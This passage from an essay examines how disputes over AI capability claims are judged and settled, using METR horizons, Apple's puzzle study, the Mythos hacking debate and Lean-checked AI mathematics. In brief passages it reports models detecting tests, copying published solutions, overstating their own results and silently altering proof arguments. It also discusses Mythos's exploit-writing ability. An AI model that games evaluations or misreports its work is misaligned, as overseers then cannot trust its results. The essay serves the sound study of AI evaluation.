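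This striking gap is a good reason not to use METR's trend line to predict how much of a company's research AI can do. But the 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR horizons, not from a measurement by METR, so it depends on that conversion as well as on METR's data. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Naam is fairer in the text than in the title. He credits METR with understanding the gap, says that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", and answers several objections, including one about impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of a real company's requests cannot succeed whatever their length, for example because the data are missing, no model will have an 80% horizon there.

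Someone who saw only the title could conclude that METR had measured its own tasks badly or that models were hardly improving, but Naam's data don't show either of these things.

Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered "not one" of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Readers can't tell how bad that is without knowing how many evaluations the models designed and how the same staff would rate designs by people. The comparison with people matters because, in METR's earlier study of software repairs, maintainers rejected about a third of even the human-written patches.

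### When a missing caveat changes a decision

Leaving out a caveat is harmless if the decision would be the same with it. Someone who only wants to know whether AI is quickly getting better at software does not need the error range. If METR's horizons were all 2.3 times too long, they would be off by about 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach any given horizon about eight months later than the chart suggests. At the faster rate reported in November, the delay would be just over four months, and few long-term plans depend on a delay of either length.

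The success rate matters much more to a manager deciding what to delegate. "Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks" suggests that a four-hour task is safe, but the model would fail about one in three tasks of that length. That may be fine for a program with good automatic tests, since failures are easy to spot and the task is easy to retry, but not for a change to a payroll system that nobody checks. According to METR's January note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Putting 98% into the formula gives a horizon of about one minute for Opus 4.6, but that number is also unreliable, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

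A buyer comparing two models needs the error range, because the ranges for individual models are so wide that a model with a 12-hour horizon may be no better than one with a 10-hour horizon. However, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate ranges suggest.

For a government worried about what a model might do unaided, the upper end of the range matters most. The headline figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, or about a day and a half of human work, but the data are also compatible with 66 hours, or more than a week and a half. An official who read only the headline figure would have no reason to prepare for the higher one.

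## Why the same result can be read as success or failure

Two people can read the same test report, including its caveats, and disagree about whether the model passed. A believer can blame a failure on testers who used the model badly, while a sceptic can dismiss a success by saying that the model had access to the answers. This is a form of the experimenter's regress, which Harry Collins found among physicists looking for gravitational waves.

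### How do you know that a detector works?

General relativity predicts that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar in a vacuum. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate, and crystals would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. In 1969 Weber reported about seven signals a day, far more than theories of the universe could easily explain.

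Six other experiments found no gravitational radiation, but they did not settle the matter. Weber found fault with all six, and his critics found fault with five of them, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter on the dispute.

To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. The usual way to tell whether an instrument is good is to see whether it gives the right result. Here the right result depends on whether the waves are there, which is what the physicists built the detector to find out. Because of this circle, someone who believed in Weber's waves could conclude that the other six detectors were bad, and someone who didn't could conclude that Weber's was. People who build lasers rarely have this problem, because they can see whether the laser produces a beam.

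Between 1972 and 1975 Collins asked members of the core set, the few physicists directly involved, how they judged one another's experiments. They mentioned honesty, the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Collins inferred that they had no scientific criteria that could decide the question. Feiten points out that this does not follow, since people may rely on reputation even when better criteria exist.

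Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, argues that the physicists did have better criteria. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by applying electrostatic pulses of known strength to the bars, and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. A detector's response to a known pulse does not depend on whether gravitational waves exist, so this test avoids the circularity. Franklin also cites independent checks. The critics analysed their data with both Weber's preferred method and their own, and found no signal with either. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in two distant detectors, but the recordings were about four hours apart.

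Collins replies that calibration also relies on an assumption, that a pulse at one end of a bar is enough like a wave acting on the whole bar. One physicist rejected that assumption and tried to calibrate with a small rotating bar that would produce gravitational effects of its own. Weber accepted the pulses, then argued that the real waves must have a different shape, because Weber's method did worse than the critics' on pulses but better on what Weber took to be waves. Collins concludes that calibration worked because it limited the excuses people would accept: "It is the control on interpretation which breaks the circle".

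Collins is right that no single test forced Weber to give up. But Franklin better explains why the other physicists were right to stop believing him, since each new excuse made his claim less plausible and no theory about the shape of the waves could correct the four-hour mistake. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, using far more sensitive instruments, but the waves are much too weak for Weber's bars to detect.

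People can also be right to believe a result that nobody else can repeat. For about 20 years, Russian physicists reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire crystals, while Western laboratories got no higher than about 50 million. The quality factor measures how long a crystal rings when struck. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Glasgow group that spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging one crystal and reached only 20 million. The group still believed the Russians because it had watched them work, and in June 1999, with a Russian colleague's help, it passed 100 million. The physics also supported the group's trust, because most mistakes in this experiment drain energy from the crystal and so lower the reading rather than raise it.

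Poor prompts, missing tools and too little computing power all lower an AI model's test score, so one success without leaked answers or human help can reveal more about the model's abilities than several failures. Leaked answers and human help raise the score. A believer can therefore blame a failure on poor testing conditions, and a sceptic can attribute a success to leaks or help. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which gives both sides another way to explain a result.

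Sometimes these explanations are correct. METR caught a model copying human solutions from the internet, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in one harness than in another. The regress begins when people use such an explanation without checking it. Both sides can then keep their views indefinitely unless they agree beforehand on what counts as a fair test.

They also have to agree on what the system is for. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) describes more than 50 years of argument about whether shooting down missiles is feasible. A defence that lets a few warheads through may be useless for a city but worth having for a field of missile silos. In 1969 the Nixon administration switched a planned system from defending cities to defending silos without changing its basic technology. A test result that was a failure for defending cities could therefore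 be a success for defending silos.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used four puzzles to test "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They chose puzzles because they worried that models had seen the problems in mathematics benchmarks during training, and because they wanted to increase the difficulty one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers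 and restacking blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the size at which they began to fail, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

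The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the result in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He also conceded that the argument is weaker because many people make mistakes with eight disks.

One objection was that some of the puzzles could not be solved. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models as failing on impossible puzzles. Apple's revised paper leaves those puzzles out but keeps its conclusion, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs up. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on solvable versions. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most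 trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work, so a large number of pairs does not by itself make the puzzle hard.

Critics also said that the models had run out of room to write their answers. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), assumed that a model has to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Apple's instructions asked for a complete list only for each possible solution the model considered. At the reply's estimate of five tokens (word fragments) per move, one list for eight disks takes about 1,300 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The reply also miscalculates the limit for Claude, which is six disks by its own formula, not "7–8". However, the objection is correct for 15 disks, since 32,767 moves would take about 164,000 tokens. Apple has dropped all puzzles with more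 than 12 disks.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had written the reply with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which is listed as first author. The Decoder reported that it was a joke filled with errors, but many readers took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as writing, "That's when I realised I'd messed up". Soon afterwards someone published "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, fairly dismissed Lawsen's reply as an "error-ridden joke", although it was right about the impossible crossings.

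The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and read the answers. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the list of moves would be too long, gave the correct method, and then gave a wrong answer without working it out. This may explain why models wrote less on harder puzzles, but it can't fully explain the failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that token limits were not the main constraint in a retest with enough room for the answers.

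A sudden collapse also doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's data. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about move 40. If half of all attempts went wrong by then at a constant error rate, the model would also fail about four in ten of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. It almost always solved those, so something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable.

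The last objection is about what "reasoning" means, so testing cannot settle it. Opus and Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks and reported very accurate results, though from few trials. Apple's researchers reject this as evidence because the program is a textbook exercise and they want to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Chan replies that a sensible person would also write a program, and that knowing when to do so is part of intelligence. The program is a success for someone who needs the puzzle solved, but it is little evidence that a model can follow a long procedure without making mistakes.

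Newer models have done much better on some of these tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that Gemini 3 Pro could order more than 100 blocks in the fewest possible moves. Conventional planning software had difficulty at about 25. To check whether the model was relying on familiar wording, the researchers disguised the puzzle as an abstract graph problem. The model still found the shortest solutions, but began to fail at about 90 blocks. The researchers also cite work in which frontier models solved problems with up to 477 blocks. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had collapsed by 30 blocks, though the versions of the puzzle differ.

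On another task, following long chains of linked items, two newer reasoning models made errors on only about 1% of the largest problems, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026). But Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still report collapses on nine puzzles, with models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, although their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a steep fall at any constant error rate. Models may always fail at some size of puzzle, as people do. The idea of a fundamental barrier is much harder to defend, since AI systems have since proved new theorems, some with machine-checked proofs.

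Hardly anyone in the dispute changed sides, although Apple's researchers withdrew some of their puzzles, Lawsen disowned the reply, and Chan conceded that the models of the time could not write out 32,767 moves. Apple's researchers and Marcus both kept their main conclusion.

### A dangerous model or a marketing stunt?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged the model too good at hacking for general release. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first.

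The announcement combined two skills: finding flaws and exploiting them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a security tester's review of the sceptics' arguments, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploiting it to making a pick that opens the lock. Many of the sceptics' arguments were about finding flaws, whereas Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Anthropic had been most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

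When a company warns that its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how powerful the product is. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a comment that the Mythos announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not test the model and it was unclear how much human help it had. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used software curl, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar charge.

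It is reasonable to suspect that the company may have restricted its model to get attention, but that suspicion is weak evidence about the model, because a company with a dangerous model would restrict it too. Sceptics also had interests. Schneier cited research by the security company AISLE, which sells a competing product and which he apparently advises. Better evidence of what the model could do had to come from tests.

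Sceptics cited AISLE's test more than any other. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. Fort said clearly that this did not show that small models could find and exploit flaws unaided. The Decoder went further in its headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

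Readers objected, for example in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, that giving a model only the relevant code leaves it little searching to do. The security company Semgrep tested this by giving stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole files. According to the security tester's review, none correctly identified either flaw, and most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed to the right part of the file.

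Another critic asked whether the small models could recognize safe code. Fort called this a fair test and ran it three times on each of six models. The models flagged a flaw in all 18 runs with the faulty FreeBSD code, but also in 12 of 18 runs with the repaired code. At those rates, if one piece of code in 100 had a flaw, only about one alarm in 67 would be real. Fort concluded that the system around a model has to filter out the model's mistakes. He later reported in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished its scan. This shows that AISLE's system is useful and that Mythos missed some flaws, but not that the small models are as capable as Mythos.

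Mythos's results in real software also supported both sides. In curl, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox's developers credited Mythos with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April. We can't tell from either result what an older model would have found with the same budget.

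The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

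Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* turned this into a finding that Mythos "can't reliably" attack hardened networks. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, said more accurately that the question was still open. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, which the first version had failed to do. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but completing the second network was a new achievement.

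Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to settle the dispute by combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good, and Epoch AI found some grounds for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, while others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. On ExploitBench, which was still hard enough to separate them, Mythos fully exploited 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5, according to the security tester's review.

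Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in this task probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. The security firm XBOW was more positive in its review. XBOW found Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws from code alone, but thought GPT-5.5, which is cheaper, was probably the better choice for most uses.

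The sceptics were wrong if they meant that Mythos was mostly hype, but they had a reasonable case if they meant that other models could already find many flaws. People changed their minds a little more over Mythos than they did over Apple's puzzles. Fort added the false-alarm test but kept the main argument. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of alarmism, replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether they were right.

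### How to calibrate an AI test

Human baselines can show whether a task is possible. At least two people without special training solved each of the 135 environments in ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. If Apple's researchers had required the same for each River Crossing puzzle, they would have noticed that some were impossible. Asking people to write out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves by hand would have shown how unusual the models' mistakes were.

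Weber's critics used pulses whose strength they already knew. The nearest equivalent in AI is a held-out item, which the model has never seen and whose answer the testers know. Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI for this reason. Repaired code is useful in the same way, because a model that reports a flaw in it is wrong. Like the pulses, these items have to be similar enough to the real task. Bohnet and colleagues note that Gemini may have failed earlier on the disguised puzzle because people rarely present problems in that form, so the disguise may have made the task harder as well as less familiar.

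Transcripts help people find out why a model failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to name the right idea but never commit to it. A low score would not distinguish these two failures. Fort published AISLE's transcripts, which let the security tester see that one prompt had hinted at where the problem was. Transcripts can still mislead readers, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

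The two sides can also agree on terms before a test. For the Tower of Hanoi, they would decide how long an answer can be, whether a program counts as an answer, and what success rate at what puzzle size would count as evidence against reasoning. For Mythos, they would give each model the same files, include repaired code among them, and set the same instructions and budget. Judges would then check the reported flaws without knowing which model found them. Apple and its critics had no such agreement, and neither did Anthropic and the sceptics.

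Agreeing on predictions in advance makes it harder, but not impossible, to explain away a bad result. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on their predictions before running a set of joint experiments. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

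## What ends a dispute about a capability

Joseph Weber never accepted that his metal bars had failed to detect gravitational waves, but the dispute ended because other physicists stopped arguing about it. Closure happens when the relevant people stop disputing a claim, whether or not their reasons are good. In a 1984 paper on the early bicycle, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker describe a maker who tried to end worries about accidents simply by advertising "almost absolute safety".

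Disputes about an AI capability can end in several ways. A company may publish a result that anyone can check, other testers may repeat it, or specialists may study and accept it. Customers may use a system every day until nobody thinks to ask whether it works. Models may also do so well on a benchmark that people lose interest in it.

The end of a dispute is stronger evidence for a claim if the dispute would probably have continued had the claim been false. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in a claim. If a check passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass should raise that person's confidence to 95%. If everyday use ends doubters' objections to 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the end of objections should raise it only to 60%.

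| Route to closure | Would it probably fail if the claim were false? |
|---|---|
| A check anyone can run | Almost always, but only for the exact claim it covers |
| Independent repetition | Usually, unless both testers made the same mistake |
| Expert acceptance | Often, if the experts examined the work and not just its source |
| Everyday use | Yes if users notice errors quickly, otherwise not |
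| Loss of interest in a benchmark | Rarely, since people also abandon a test when leaked answers push the scores up |

Mathematics is the best field for comparing these routes, because mathematicians have had to decide what to believe about many AI results since October 2025.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

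This dispute ended quickly because anyone could look up the papers. After Bloom's correction, it was still true that GPT-5 could find solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. Mathematicians including Terence Tao thought this smaller claim described something useful in itself.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a new general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved his 80-year-old conjecture about the answer, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that AI could not solve such problems.

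### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

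Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

OpenAI also published how many problems the model had attempted, which companies often leave out. The model was given about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it produced something worth posting on roughly one in eleven, and some of those results were partial. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.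 These figures support the claim that the model can solve open problems, but it would probably fail on any particular one.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. None of the three that OpenAI withdrew did.

### What a proof checker settles

The code is in Lean, which Epoch also chose for its set of Erdős problems. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows logically. No mathematician can personally check every result they use, and the kernel eases this problem, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

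Checking AI-written code takes more than running the kernel once. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions: whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel.

The statement is the hardest part to automate. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and can't be proved. An error that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If a careless translator wrote a theorem about "every even number that is also odd", Lean would accept a proof at once, because there are no such numbers.

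An expert can spot a mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a fairly good argument, though it sounds like the experimenter's regress. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably lack a real group, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. The argument doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the list too broad.

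Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but someone who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that a computer had checked the whole conjecture.

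Kernels can have bugs too. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a different bug in each. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

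Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that independent checking still works. The checker Nanoda's author had fixed its bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create a different proof assistant, is less impressed by independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Repeating any test can add little if the repeat shares the original's flaws. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design, so its agreement would have been very weak evidence.

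Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote one called con-leche, along with a proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of the kernel. Some people had worried that AI agents would secretly exploit kernel bugs instead of finding real proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports only cases where somebody had asked for an exploit.

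### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and had no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

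The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they answered Buzzard's four questions. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Everyone had in effect agreed on what would count as success before the proof existed, whereas Apple and its critics never agreed on what would count.

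Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check and published the scripts so others could repeat it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the check, but this matters little because anyone can run the same checkers without it.

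On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A colleague had already spent months on the draft. Torres notes that within hours, readers told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

Mathematicians can now be confident that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true without knowing why. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put the result on the hypothesis last. Rubinstein's own guide, written with AI help, runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Experts had got further in understanding an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What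 Happens Now?* (2026).

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it concerns what should be called a "proof". Someone who accepts it can still agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that Claude helped establish it.

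### Is it new, and who did it?

A proof checker doesn't check whether a result has already been published. If GPT-5 had translated the ten Erdős solutions it found into Lean, the code would have passed every check, but Weil's claim would still have been wrong because the solutions had already been published. Establishing that a result is new takes a good search and people who know the literature. Referees can do this, so it is some evidence of novelty that journals have accepted proofs by Axiom's system, with explanations written by mathematicians.

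Lean code also does not show how much people contributed. Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the prompts, because nobody outside the company can run the model.

A correct proof does not settle disputes over who deserves credit for it or whether the work followed academic norms. Credit was already in dispute in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes an argument over how much of the solution came from humans and how much from machines. A month before the announcement, experts had accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in its mathematics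 papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

Correct code also does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow the written one. An AI translator that has to produce working code may repair or replace a faulty argument without reporting the change. The theorem is still proved, but readers cannot assume that Lean has checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this is a worst-case result and does not show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

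### Checking by multiplication

People can check some results without special software. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer.

The record for factoring a public RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The larger number has about 270 digits, and an ordinary computer can multiply its factors in a fraction of a second. Anyone can therefore check the result without trusting Anthropic, which isn't possible with cryptographic findings that the companies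 keep secret.

Multiplying the factors together confirms that they are correct, but it doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. This is evidence of skilled engineering but not of a new factoring method.

Weis also said that many organisations with large collections of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys, but this is a projection. By the usual estimate for the best known method, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. A large data centre may well manage it, but nobody can confirm this by multiplying the factors of a smaller number.

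### Everyday use and loss of interest

Mathematicians are also starting to take AI's skill with Lean for granted. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow to check their own papers. In his introduction to the post, Buzzard wrote that he would probably not have believed it in 2024. Everyday use like this is good evidence because Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, and the user sees the rejection.

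Frequent citation is much weaker evidence. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT had a "large positive" effect on students' performance. Other authors cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over concerns about its reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Most people who cite a study do not reanalyse it, so very few of those who cited this one may have checked it. The retraction shows that the study was a poor reason to believe ChatGPT helps students, but not that ChatGPT fails to help them.

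A dispute can end because people lose interest, even if nobody has learned the answer. Nobody settled whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems helped o3 in December 2024, but few people still argue about it because newer models have scored so much higher. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. This shows that they can do the items on it, provided the answers did not leak, but the broader claim about the ability still needs other evidence.

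### Research that no program can check

No program checks open-ended research the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers an AI model's error rate, but people have to judge whether the comparison was fair, the explanation is right and the question was worth asking.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested two models on a task with a measurable result. The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

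Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so Epoch could not tell how much of the improvement came from better research skills. The comparison was also demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had worked. Many of human researchers' ideas fail, so the percentages do not show how the models compare with a typical human attempt.

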